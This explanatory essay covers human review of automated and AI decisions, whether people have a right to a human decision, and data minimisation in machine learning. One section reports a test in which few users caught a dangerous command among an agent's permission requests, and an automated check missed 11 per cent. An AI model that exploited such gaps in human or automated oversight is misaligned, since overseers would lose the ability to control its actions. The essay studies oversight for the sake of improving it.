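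Quoted sources help officers check statements more than they help them find omissions. An officer can check a statement against the cited page in half a minute, but she has to read the rest of the file to be sure that nothing important is missing.

The bank could measure such errors by having its officers redo a random 1,000 of its 10,000 daily decisions, which would take about 22 reviewers instead of 222. If they found ten errors, the true error rate would probably be between 0.5 and 1.8 per cent. The sample would reveal a serious deterioration in the model, but it wouldn't correct any mistakes among the other 9,000 decisions.

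Models have improved, but their work still needs checking. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

The evaluation organisation METR has also found models weaker at judgement than at coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason is that developers can train models most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Models therefore tend to be least reliable, and most in need of human review, on the tasks that take the most effort to check.

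### Agents that take many steps

An AI agent carries out a task in steps, using tools and choosing what to do next. At the bank, an agent might fetch an applicant's statements, classify her transactions, look up her employer, estimate her spare income and draft the decision.

Suppose this takes 30 steps, the agent gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, and no later step corrects an earlier mistake. About 26 per cent of files would then contain at least one error. If officers had to approve every step, the bank's 10,000 decisions would produce 300,000 requests a day. At ten seconds per request, that would occupy 111 people. If an officer saw only the final draft, she might never learn that the agent had counted a one-off gift as salary.

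AI agents can complete increasingly long tasks. METR measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months. A ten-minute review of a 27-hour task would take less than 1 per cent of the time a skilled person would need to do the work. The reviewer also can't assume the model succeeded, because it fails at half the tasks of that length.

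The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their exact values. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under different assumptions, but that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

Models may also perform worse at work than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with figures from inside AI companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. None of these tasks are decisions about loans or benefits, so the findings can't show how long an agent could handle such cases reliably. They do suggest that reviewers will have more work to check behind each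 result.

There is better evidence on how people respond when an agent keeps asking for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97 per cent of requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39 per cent of whole plans.

Most of the individual requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate could be reasonable. To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers stopped it. The share who did was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

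An automated check stopped 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so requiring both checks would have stopped only about 90 per cent. The developer Willison points out that the automated check still let 11 per cent through, though he agrees that constantly asking people to click "OK" won't make them behave safely.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because customers get more work from an agent that doesn't stop to ask permission. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake would not damage their own projects. But people don't always take more care when their own work is at risk, since a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

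The difference between plans and single actions suggests that people pay more attention to one substantial question than to a hundred small ones. This evidence is inconclusive, because users may reject a plan as a matter of taste rather than because they found a fault in it. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Volume is often a choice

Organisations often choose how many decisions to make, although the staffing calculation assumes a fixed 10,000. Cigna, for example, chose to dispute small claims it had previously paid. Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme is a more serious example.

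Australia's welfare agency had long checked the earnings reported by people on benefits against tax office records. Its staff looked into about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and could ask employers for payslips before demanding money back. Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, removed most of this human checking and raised the number to about 20,000 a week.

The program often averaged a person's annual income over 26 fortnights, even though entitlement to benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings. The program would spread her 13,000 dollars over the whole year, treat her as having earned 500 dollars in every fortnight, and calculate a debt. People in her position had to prove that they didn't owe the money, sometimes with payslips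 from years earlier.

In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful. It had raised about 1.76 billion Australian dollars in such debts against about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, concluded that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

Having an official approve each letter as quickly as Cigna's reviewers worked would not have fixed Robodebt, because the calculation itself was unlawful. The valuable human work had been obtaining payslips, which show what someone actually earned in a given fortnight. This work also limited the agency to the number of debts its staff could investigate.

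This reply to the critics is strongest when the organisation starts the case. An agency can choose how many old debts to pursue, but it can't control how many people lose their jobs in a recession and apply for benefits. Reviewing every application could then delay payments that people need immediately. Even then, the organisation can often reduce the work by automating favourable decisions. If the bank refuses 2,000 of its 10,000 applicants and reviews only those refusals, at ten minutes per review, it needs 44 reviewers instead of 222.

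### Which decisions can still be reviewed one by one?

Individual review works best when the decision can wait, the reviewer can get evidence that settles the main question, and the harm from an error would far outweigh the effort of the review.

| Decision | Is it practical to review each one? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a loan | Yes | Ten minutes costs little compared with the loan, and an officer can check payslips and missed payments |
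| Demanding repayment of benefits | Yes | The agency controls the number of cases, and payslips can settle them |
| Refusing to pay for a cheap medical test | Yes, if the insurer makes fewer refusals | Proper review may cost more than the claim |
| Blocking a suspicious card payment | Only afterwards | The bank must decide within seconds |
| Relying on an AI summary of a long file | Partly | Quotations expose false statements, but finding omissions means reading the file |
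| Approving each step an agent takes | No | People stop paying attention after dozens of requests |

These answers concern whether a reviewer can do the job. How accurately she does it still depends on her skill and the machine's error rate. When the system is an AI agent, the reviewer can at least examine its plan and final result. If an important decision depends on an AI summary, someone has to read the original file, which may remove most of the saving from using the summary.

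If an organisation lacks the resources to review a serious decision properly, having an employee sign it doesn't help the people affected. A European bank that openly relies on the contract exception must still have a person review a refusal if the applicant asks. Signing without a proper review doesn't remove that duty, but applicants may believe that a person has already considered their case and never ask.

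## Do people have a right to a human decision even if the machine decides better?

People probably don't have a general right to a human decision when a machine decides better. Most of the reasons people give for such a right support something narrower, such as a chance to correct the facts or an explanation of the result. An organisation can often provide these without putting a person in charge of every decision. The case for a human is much stronger when the decision is about what someone deserves, as in criminal sentencing.

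### What the claim would have to survive

Suppose tests confirm that the bank's model wrongly refuses 4 in every 100 reliable applicants, while its officers wrongly refuse 7. If an applicant who knows this still asks for an officer, and she has a right to a human decision, the bank must agree, even though this makes a wrongful refusal more likely. Some rights do work like this. Criminal defendants in the United States may represent themselves, even if a lawyer would get them a better result.

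In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq examined the possible grounds for such a right, focusing on governments that use machine learning to hand out benefits or penalties. He concluded that none of them justifies the right in general. He first had to define the right, because people choose the data, design and purpose of every model, and in that sense no decision is purely automated. On his reading, the right must mean that a person considers the individual case after the machine has classified it. *The right to human decision* adds that the line between human and AI decisions will blur further as people and AI make decisions together.

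Adams-Prassl asks a different question: whether the right in Article 22 of the GDPR is still fit for its various purposes, from accurate decisions to individual dignity. He concludes that it "has failed on all counts". A right can fail in practice even if the reasons for it are good, so his verdict would be a reason to redesign the right even if Huq were wrong. But "all counts" seems too harsh. The Austrian phone customer won an explanation under a rule that uses Article 22's definition of automated decisions, so the article has at least helped people learn the reasons for automated refusals.

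### Accuracy needs a right answer

If the machine decides better, accuracy is an argument against a right to a human decision. Huq adds that American constitutional law guarantees a procedure that keeps errors acceptably rare across all cases, not a correct decision in each one. That is why courts can convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt while knowing that some defendants will be innocent. He also doubts that returning decisions to people would solve the problem of a model that makes more mistakes about one racial group than another. A bail tool can't equalise all the common measures of such errors at once, and human judges face the same problem and probably make more errors.

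In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) question whether "better" means anything for some decisions. There is a correct answer to whether a defendant committed a burglary, but not to how long he should spend in prison. An algorithm can estimate how likely he is to reoffend, but it can't determine how much that likelihood should count against him, which depends on what punishment is for. The estimate is also hard to check, because the sentence affects whether he reoffends, through the training he gets in prison, the people he meets there and how people treat him after his release.

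A court that compares a judge with an algorithm on their forecasts of reoffending has already assumed that sentences should depend on the risk of reoffending. Someone who thinks the punishment should fit the crime could accept that the algorithm forecasts better and still see no reason to follow it.

Huq agrees up to a point, since he considers machines unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element, now and for the foreseeable future. But he attributes this to the limits of the technology, so his objection would no longer apply if machines became good at moral judgement, whereas a true right to a human decision would. He was writing before large language models could discuss punishment fluently, but fluency is weak evidence of good judgement. Even if a model argued superbly, it would still be unclear who had authorised it to choose between deterrence, retribution and rehabilitation.

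### Being heard

Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq takes the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil and treats it as the strongest case for human review, since the person affected may have information that nobody else can supply.

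He still rejects the right, mainly because of how review would affect everyone else's decisions. His chief example is American federal sentencing, where until 2005 judges had to follow guidelines that worked like a simple algorithm, converting facts about the crime and the offender into a range of sentences. The Supreme Court then made the guidelines advisory. Differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

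This example is less decisive than it seems, because more variation in sentencing is not necessarily worse. Huq concedes that nobody can tell which differences are unjustified without a theory of why courts punish. But the racial disparities are harder to defend, because they appeared between defendants with similar crimes and records.

Huq next objects that wealth and education may be better predictors of who asks for review than the merits of the case. For every Catherine Taylor with a genuine grievance, he imagines an "Elizabeth Taylor" who deserved her refusal but tells a good story, and the reviewer has no easy way to tell the two apart. If the Elizabeths win, someone else may go without a home that the programme could have given them.

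The strength of Huq's objection depends on what the reviewer can check. Reviewers do comparatively well when they can test a claim against a record, and a mistaken entry in a background check can be tested against documents. The objection is stronger when an applicant says she has changed her ways, or that her next job is certain, and nothing in the file can confirm it.

He also argues that review is pointless when the law fixes in advance which facts matter. If the speed limit is 50 miles an hour, a driver's reasons for doing 60 are irrelevant, however good they are. But she might also say that she sold the car the week before. She would then be objecting that the authority applied the right rule to the wrong person, as the housing programme may have done with Taylor, rather than asking for an exception.

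Finally, Huq would rather repair the model for everyone than correct its mistakes for those who complain. Agencies should repair their models, but Taylor needed housing before the next version of the software was ready. Agencies can also learn what needs repair from complaints like hers, and Huq accepts that individual reviews can help diagnose a model's faults.

So being heard is a good reason to give people a way to change the result, but a weaker reason to insist on a human listener. The driver could upload the bill of sale, and a program could compare it with the vehicle register in seconds. Conversely, a bank could employ excellent officers and never let them speak to an applicant. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) makes a related criticism of research on human oversight, which mostly examines whether the judge, doctor or recruiter uses AI well.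 Ji thinks it matters more whether the person being judged has a chance to understand and question the decision.

### Being given reasons

An applicant may care less about speaking than about learning why the bank refused her. Huq doubts two common assumptions, that a human can tell her and that a machine can't. Psychologists have no agreed account of how the brain produces a decision, and people often can't explain their own decisions. Officials also make many important decisions without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court typically doesn't explain why it declines to hear an appeal, and legislatures can change people's lives without justifying each clause.

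Huq adds that a model does rest on reasons, which its designers supplied when they chose its purpose and data. The designers can explain why the bank considers payment history, but the applicant wants to know which missed payment led to her refusal. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this gap in the Austrian case by requiring an explanation of how the bureau had used the customer's own data.

A country can give people a right to reasons for a decision without giving them a right to have a human make it. A contribution to Oxford Law Blogs (2026) proposes that Britain give everyone refused credit a right to reasons, whether a person, a machine or both made the decision. American lenders already have to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. The author expects such a duty to also discourage discrimination, because lenders that have to explain their decisions will make them more carefully.

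This approach also covers a loan officer who turns someone down on a hunch, which Article 22 does not. It doesn't ensure that the stated reason is the real one. People invent respectable reasons for their prejudices, and a language model's justifications are no more reliable, so in both cases someone has to compare the stated reasons with the pattern of decisions.

### Dignity and the hope of mercy

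"Dignity" is hard to test as a reason for a human decision because people mean different things by it. Huq cites a survey of US Supreme Court opinions that found five meanings, including equality, liberty and personal integrity. He points out that if dignity means not feeling humiliated, a machine may protect it better. Someone who claims welfare in person may have to expose her failings to a hurried, powerful stranger who may dislike her. If she claims through software, she doesn't face a person who might look down on her, and nobody else in the queue can overhear.

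Another version of the argument is that the state must treat people as individuals, whereas using a model means judging them by what similar people did. Huq replies that human judgement relies on generalisations too. But he thinks the objection has some merit when the decision is about blame. He gives the example of a laptop whose screen is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, infers from this that it is blue now. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. Both beliefs are reasonable, but only the friend's would have been different if the screen had been another colour.

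A penalty should rest on evidence about what the person did. If a city fined drivers because people like them usually park illegally, a driver would have nothing to gain from parking legally. Forecasts such as credit scores don't have this problem to the same degree, since they aren't accusations. This limit on the evidence an authority may use for punishment applies equally to a human official who relies on statistics.

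Huq mentions a well-known dignity ruling from 2006, in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane, because the law treated the people on board as objects. The law left that decision to human beings, but respect for dignity ruled out the act itself, whoever gave the order.

Mercy, though, requires someone with discretion. A person who accepts that the rules count against her may still hope that somebody will make an exception. Huq replies that nobody is entitled to mercy, so the hope of it can't be the basis of a right. But a prisoner who has no right to a pardon may well have a right to ask someone who has the power to grant one.

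In college admissions, for example, Solove and Matsumi want a fair degree of consistency with some "swerves" for special cases, and they say machines struggle when told to be inconsistent. Current language models can probably follow that instruction better than the systems of 2024 could, but an institution would still have to trust the model to set aside its rules in circumstances nobody had foreseen. People don't show mercy evenly either, and the racial gaps in American sentencing may partly reflect whom judges found sympathetic.

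A few defenders worry less about the person judged than about everyone else. Bhorat, in *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, argues that people learn to make good moral and political choices by making them, and lose the ability if machines take over. The jury is probably the best example, because it asks ordinary citizens to decide. The argument applies less to loans, which bank employees decided before banks used models. Huq considers similar benefits of human deciders, including judges' freedom to develop the law as new cases arise. He replies that these benefits give a society reason to keep people in certain roles, but don't give each individual a claim to a human decision.

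### When everyone meets the same mistake

Solove and Matsumi defend human inconsistency because it keeps any one bias from affecting everyone. They argue that removing race and gender from a model's data doesn't prevent that, because a model always favours some traits over others and may disadvantage new groups.

The bank's figures show how much this could matter. Suppose five banks serve the town, and a reliable borrower applies to each in turn until one accepts her.

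| Who decides | Wrongly refused by the first bank | Wrongly refused by all five |
|---|---|---|
| One model that all five banks share | 4 in 100 | 4 in 100 |
| Officers whose mistakes are unrelated | 7 in 100 | Fewer than 2 in a million |
| Officers who all share the same prejudices | 7 in 100 | 7 in 100 |

The model is more accurate than the loan officers at every bank, yet it leaves a far larger number of reliable borrowers without a loan than officers whose mistakes are unrelated. This is the strongest argument for human deciders that accepts the machine's superior accuracy. But it depends on the officers' mistakes being unrelated, and people in the same profession often share prejudices. In the European experiment on hiring and lending, the professionals favoured Germans when they decided without AI.

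The argument also supports variety more than it supports humans. Five unrelated models, each wrong about 4 borrowers in 100, would do even better than the officers in the second row. Banks may find it hard to keep their models unrelated if they buy their data from the same bureau. The advantage of a shared model is that correcting a mistake once corrects it everywhere, provided that someone notices it.

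A criminal defendant, unlike the borrower, can't take his case to four other courts. When different judges make different errors, no single group bears all the harm, but a defendant's sentence depends partly on which judge he gets, and an appeal may not correct a sentence that is too harsh.

### Life, freedom and force

Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, told a Vatican meeting on AI that people must never delegate certain decisions. He gave the example of someone whose name is entered on a list of suspects or in a border-control database, and who risks becoming a mere piece of data. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, quotes him in English as saying that decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force must stay under "effective, informed, and responsible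 human oversight".

Leo also quoted his encyclical of May 2026, which says that AI has no body, feels neither joy nor pain, and doesn't know from the inside what love, work or responsibility mean. Together, these remarks suggest the argument that someone who takes away another person's freedom should be able to understand what that person is losing. A better forecast would not meet this requirement, and neither would an applicant's feeling that software is less judgemental than a clerk.

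A secular reader can accept this argument too, since it needs no religious premise. In Leo's statement, "never delegate" means that a person decides, while "oversight" could mean that a person supervises a system that decides. An official who reviews a border database once a quarter would satisfy a loose reading of "oversight" but clearly violate "never delegate". The word "effective" rules out rubber-stamping, but the statement doesn't specify how closely a human must consider each name on the list.

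The argument also covers fewer decisions than Article 22, because refusing someone a loan doesn't take away their life or freedom. Leo's other concern, responsibility, applies to more decisions. He opposes giving AI systems legal personality because it could obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed facing a "faceless entity".

### Who takes the blame?

Requiring a human signature can put the blame for a failure on someone who had little power to prevent it, even though it seems a simple way to make sure that someone is responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

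One of her examples is aviation, where American rules make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft even though software controls it for most of a flight. Regulators certify an autopilot as working properly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. But long periods of automated flight dull pilots' attention and skills, so the handover comes when they are least prepared. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, investigators could point to no autopilot malfunction under the certification standard, which left the failure with the pilots.

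Something similar happened after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software failed to recognise her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, which might have stopped it in time. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, and the safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and intervene, faced possible criminal charges. The driver may well have been looking at a screen instead of the road. Elish argues that blaming the driver leaves out the company that designed a job people are known to do badly.

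Blame doesn't always shift to the human operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing anything was wrong, and months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story broke. Elish studied accidents and press coverage, not legal liability or routine paperwork, so her cases show how blame can shift but not how often it does in banks or welfare offices.

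However, the conditions do exist there. An officer who signs hundreds of refusals a day did not choose the model, the cut-off or her workload, but her name is on every refusal if they turn out to be discriminatory. A contribution to Verfassungsblog (2025) makes the same complaint about the AI Act, arguing that it assumes overseers have almost superhuman abilities to monitor and interpret systems they may not fully understand.

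The need for someone to be responsible is therefore a reason against appointing reviewers in name only, and a good reason to hold to account whoever has real control. If a bill is wrong, that could be the company that chose the system, since it can refund the money. This would also answer Leo's worry about a faceless entity, provided the company has to name someone who handles complaints and can settle them.

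### What people prefer, and what that settles

People sometimes choose a human over a machine that works better. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using an effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. Huq reports that residents had pressed for human decisions, which found defective pipes far less often. He also cites a 2018 survey in which most patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care. The survey is weak evidence about attitudes to machines, because a virtual appointment may well be a video call with a doctor.

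Other evidence, however, suggests that some people are satisfied with automated decisions. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese describes eBay's automated service for disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who have used it are apparently more likely to return to eBay than customers who never had a dispute. He suspects that many people would prefer an automated agency to one that makes them wait years for a decision. But online shoppers choose to use eBay and usually have a modest sum at stake, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to how defendants or benefit claimants would feel.

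None of this evidence reflects the past two years, in which many more people have become used to AI. It also doesn't measure whether people would want a human to decide even if the machine made fewer errors. A survey could test this by telling people the error rates of both and then asking who should decide. It should ask separately about the first decision and the appeal, since people might be happy for a machine to decide until it refuses them.

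Even if a large majority of people wanted humans to make these decisions, that alone would not establish a right to a human decision. Huq suggests that the wish may be little more than an "aesthetic preference", and that the next generation may find automated decisions ordinary. Preferences can also be unfair, as when a customer would rather deal with an officer of his own race.

It is reasonable to let people choose between a human and a machine when they bear the consequences themselves. A loan applicant who insists on a human officer accepts a higher risk of being wrongly refused, and that risk is hers to take. But applicants with poor scores have the most to gain from switching to an officer, and every bad loan the officer approves costs the bank money. In a bail hearing, the risk falls on strangers, because a defendant who picks the more lenient decider may go on to hurt someone.

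### A prison sentence and a parking fine

The reasons for a human decision carry very different weight in these two cases, although both are penalties.

| Reason | Prison sentence | Parking fine |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A poor guide, because no sentence is simply correct | Favours the machine if it records number plates and times more reliably |
| Being heard | Favours a judge who can weigh remorse and hardship | Requires an easy way to correct the record |
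| Reasons | The defendant needs an argument that a higher court can test | The photograph, the time and the rule are enough |
| Dignity | Strong, since the state takes away freedom and assigns blame | Weak |
| Mercy | Strong, since circumstances vary in ways no list can cover | Favours a person on request, for excuses the rules did not foresee |
| Responsibility | Requires a judge with real control over the result | The city can refund the money |

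A driver who stopped on a yellow line because her passenger was having a heart attack should be able to explain that to a person. If a ten-minute review costs about 6 euros, a city can afford one for each such appeal against a 60-euro fine, but it has no good reason to have an officer check every fine before sending it.

The right to a human decision is defensible for a prison sentence even if a machine forecasts better, because a sentence also expresses a judgement about blame. A judge who merely follows a risk score would not satisfy that right. Solove and Matsumi warn that a score draws attention towards what it measures and away from how much, if at all, reoffending should count. They cite an experiment in which the warnings that Wisconsin requires with COMPAS scores had no significant effect on people's decisions. To protect the right, a court might therefore have the judge form a view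 of the sentence before seeing any score, or do without the score.

The bank's refusal is closer to the parking fine. It is based on a forecast and involves no blame, and the applicant can usually try another lender. Her claim becomes stronger if every lender relies on the same bureau, because a single wrong score could stop her from borrowing anywhere. In that case she would need a second assessment that doesn't depend on the score, which either an officer or a different model could provide.

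## Can AI systems be built and used on the minimum of personal data?

A system with one fixed task can often run on far less personal data than its operator holds, provided the operator accepts slightly worse results. The law doesn't specify how much worse the results must be allowed to get, so two firms could apply the data minimisation rule in good faith and keep very different amounts. General-purpose AI fits the rule poorly, because developers train a model before anyone knows what people will use it for. A firm that uses such a model for a particular job can still limit the personal data it feeds in.

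### The smallest dataset that still works

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, turned the legal rule into an optimisation problem. Imagine the bank's records as a table with a row for each past borrower and a column for each kind of information. For every cell, the bank either keeps the entry or hides it. It looks for the smallest number of entries that satisfies this condition:

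L(kept) − L(all) ≤ α

L is the model's loss, a number that rises as its predictions get worse. L(all) is the loss of a model trained on the whole table, and L(kept) is the loss of a model trained only on the entries the bank keeps. The bank measures both losses on the whole table. The tolerance, α, is the largest drop in quality the bank will accept.

In a lending example from Ganesh and colleagues, the bank decides cell by cell which data to keep, so it can keep different facts about different people. Income matters for everyone, but medical history may matter for only some applicants.

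Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a realistic table. Six kinds of information on 1,000 borrowers give 2^6,000 possible selections, a number with more than 1,800 digits, and the bank would have to train a model on each. Researchers therefore use shortcuts that find a small selection without proving that it is the smallest.

Suppose the bank holds six columns of data on each borrower: payment history, income, employer, rent, current-account records and address. For simplicity, it either keeps or hides each column entirely. With all six, its model misclassifies 40 of 1,000 past borrowers. Tests with fewer columns might give these results.

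| Extra mistakes the bank accepts per 1,000 borrowers | Smallest set of data |
|---|---|
| 0 | All six kinds |
| 1 | Payment history, income, rent and account records |
| 5 | Payment history, plus either income or account records |
| 20 | Payment history alone |

"Necessary" could therefore mean anything from one kind of data to six. The third row also has two correct answers, each containing two kinds of data. One includes income, which is a single number, while the other includes account records, which show where the applicant shops, which clinic she pays and which causes she supports. A bank that only counts kinds of data has no reason to prefer the less intrusive set.

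The bank also has to commit to a purpose before it runs the test. If it could add "tracing borrowers who move" afterwards, address would count as necessary in every row.

The question of how little personal data is enough applies both to the past borrowers whose records train the model and to the new applicant whose details go into it. A bank might need thousands of full records to discover that two facts are enough, and then ask each new applicant for only those two.

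### How many film ratings does a recommender need?

Most of the early experiments were on recommender systems, which suggest films, songs or products. These systems show the problem clearly because a streaming service can show films without knowing anything about the viewer, but personal data may improve its suggestions.

Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) argued in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* that a purpose such as "improving user experience" is too general to meet the legal standard. They replaced it with a measurable target, the accuracy of the recommendations. Using film ratings from about 2,500 people, they gave the system all the ratings from 70 per cent of them and limited the ratings it received from the rest. The table shows the typical error in stars, on a scale from half a star to five, when the researchers picked each person's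 ratings at random.

| Ratings used per person | Share of the person's data withheld | Error, nearest-neighbour method | Error, matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All available | None | 0.915 | 0.818 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.963 | 0.828 |
| 7 | 90% | 1.013 | 0.843 |
| 1 | 99% | 1.062 | 0.876 |

The nearest-neighbour method finds people with similar tastes, while matrix factorisation summarises each person and film as a short list of numbers. With matrix factorisation, withholding 79 per cent of someone's ratings raised the average error by only a hundredth of a star.

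Two features of the experiment make this result look better than it is. Most ratings are middling, with three of the ten possible scores making up 61 per cent of the total, so even a crude guess is rarely far off. The system also had complete data on most users, which is partly why the others could share less. A service that minimised everyone's data might do worse.

The averages also hide large losses for some individuals. Biega and colleagues therefore distinguish a global rule, which protects average quality, from a per-user rule, which protects quality for each person. A firm can discard much less data under the per-user rule. It also can't easily predict who will get worse results. For the nearest-neighbour method, traits such as the number and variety of someone's ratings explained at most about a tenth of the differences between users.

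### What a 2 per cent tolerance changes

In *What Data is Really Necessary?*, Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025) looked for a separate minimum for each user, the smallest part of their viewing or listening history that preserved a set share of the quality of their recommendations. They tested two models, a leading one called EASE and a common baseline called ItemKNN, with several methods for choosing what to remove. The table gives the best result in each case.

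| Model and dataset | History kept for 98% of full quality | History kept for 100% of full quality |
|---|---|---|
| EASE, Netflix | 49.3% | 98.5% |
| EASE, MovieLens | 60.8% | 98.7% |
| EASE, Million Song | 67.3% | 97.8% |
| ItemKNN, Netflix | 27.0% | 92.5% |
| ItemKNN, MovieLens | 15.5% | 99.9% |
| ItemKNN, Million Song | 49.1% | 88.2% |

A firm that accepts no loss in recommendation quality can claim to need almost all of each user's history. Accepting a 2 per cent loss would let it discard between a third and five-sixths of that history. Choosing how much loss to accept means judging how much a slightly better recommendation is worth, and engineers have no special authority to make that judgement.

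ItemKNN needs less data but gives worse recommendations. On the Netflix data, EASE scored 0.375 on a measure of ranking quality with about half of each user's history, while ItemKNN scored 0.324 with all of it. If a regulator told firms to use whichever model needs the least data, users could get worse recommendations than EASE would produce from about half their history.

Leysen and colleagues also found that people with long histories could usually spare a larger share of their data, though the share varied widely among people with equally long histories. They suspect that unusual or varied tastes take more data to capture. A simple rule, for example keeping everyone's last fifty films, would therefore keep too much about some people and too little about others. They conclude that a universal standard of necessity would be hard to implement.

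These methods require the firm to hold someone's full history before it can work out which parts to delete, so they offer little to someone who distrusts the firm. A firm can reduce the problem by studying a limited group, ideally volunteers, and then collecting less from everyone else. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field's scattered methods, describes techniques of this kind. The firm uses some detailed records to learn how coarse its questions can be, and might then ask new customers for an age band instead of a date of birth.

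### Does a smaller dataset protect people better?

Lawmakers require data minimisation largely because thieves can't steal and employees can't misuse data that a firm doesn't have. Ganesh and colleagues tested how much of this protection a firm gets just by making its dataset smaller.

The data minimisation methods could discard most of the training data with a small loss of accuracy. On records of 11,162 customers from a bank's telemarketing campaign, a model trained on 18.75 per cent of the entries was 2 per cent less accurate than one trained on all of them, and a model trained on 6.25 per cent was 5 per cent less accurate.

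The researchers ran one method five times with different random settings, keeping a quarter of the entries each time, and no two of the datasets overlapped by more than 25.51 per cent. If the overlap is a share of the entries kept, that is about what two random quarters of a table would have in common. The bank could therefore have chosen among many different minimal sets on privacy grounds, with little loss of accuracy.

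The researchers then simulated two attacks on the reduced data. In re-identification, an attacker who already has information about someone looks for the matching record. In reconstruction, the attacker fills in missing entries from the ones that remain, which is possible because facts about people are often correlated. For example, an attacker can infer a good deal about an applicant's income from her rent and employer.

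Both risks generally fell as the dataset shrank, but often by a much smaller proportion. In a collection of 1,797 images of handwritten digits, most methods left the re-identification risk near its maximum even after removing about 80 per cent of the data. Removing columns also did little to prevent re-identification, because a few remaining details could still single someone out. Removing randomly chosen people's records worked better, because those people could no longer be re-identified from the dataset.

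The re-identification test shows that the number of entries is a poor measure of privacy. However, the attacker in the test had the complete original data to compare with the reduced version. A real attacker would usually know less, so the results don't show how often such an attack would succeed in practice.

As a fairly simple remedy, Ganesh and colleagues adjusted the method to favour removing details with many distinct values, such as phone numbers, before details that many people share. On the digit images, this cut the re-identification risk by more than half for the same loss of accuracy. A bank could likewise discard account records before income, even though each is one column in its table.

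Aslam, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Only What's Necessary*, measure privacy loss alongside detection in a system that looks for unusual events in surveillance video. They reduce the footage by skipping frames, removing backgrounds and blurring or masking people. One model then tries to detect the events, and another to infer private attributes such as gender and skin tone. They discard any reduction setting if another does at least as well on every measure and better on one. Somebody still has to choose among the remaining settings, either by weighting privacy against detection or by setting a limit on the privacy loss.

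### Protecting data without collecting less

Several techniques protect personal data without necessarily reducing how much of it a system uses. The table shows how the bank might use five methods that Staab and colleagues review.

| Technique | What the bank would do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Coarser questions | Ask for an income band instead of an exact figure | Less detail can make forecasts worse |
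| Federated learning | Train the model partly on customers' own phones and collect only the updates | A curious bank can extract training examples from the updates |
| Computing on encrypted data | Calculate a score without reading the inputs | It takes heavy computing, and the trained model can leak as much as before |
| Synthetic data | Share artificial records that resemble the real ones | The bank must first collect real records, and the generator may memorise some |
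| Differential privacy | Add random noise during training to hide each person's influence | The model needs more data to reach the same accuracy |

Differential privacy gives the most precise guarantee. If two datasets differ only in one person's record, the probability of any set of results under one dataset may be at most e^ε times the probability under the other, plus a small allowance δ. When ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, adding the applicant's record can raise the probability of any result by no more than about 10.5 per cent. Someone who studies the finished model can therefore learn very little about whether the applicant was in the data.

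But the bank may have to collect more people's records to make up for the noise. The bank would then protect customers better against outsiders who examine the model, but a theft of its files would expose more people. A regulator who looked only at the amount of data would count this as a change for the worse.

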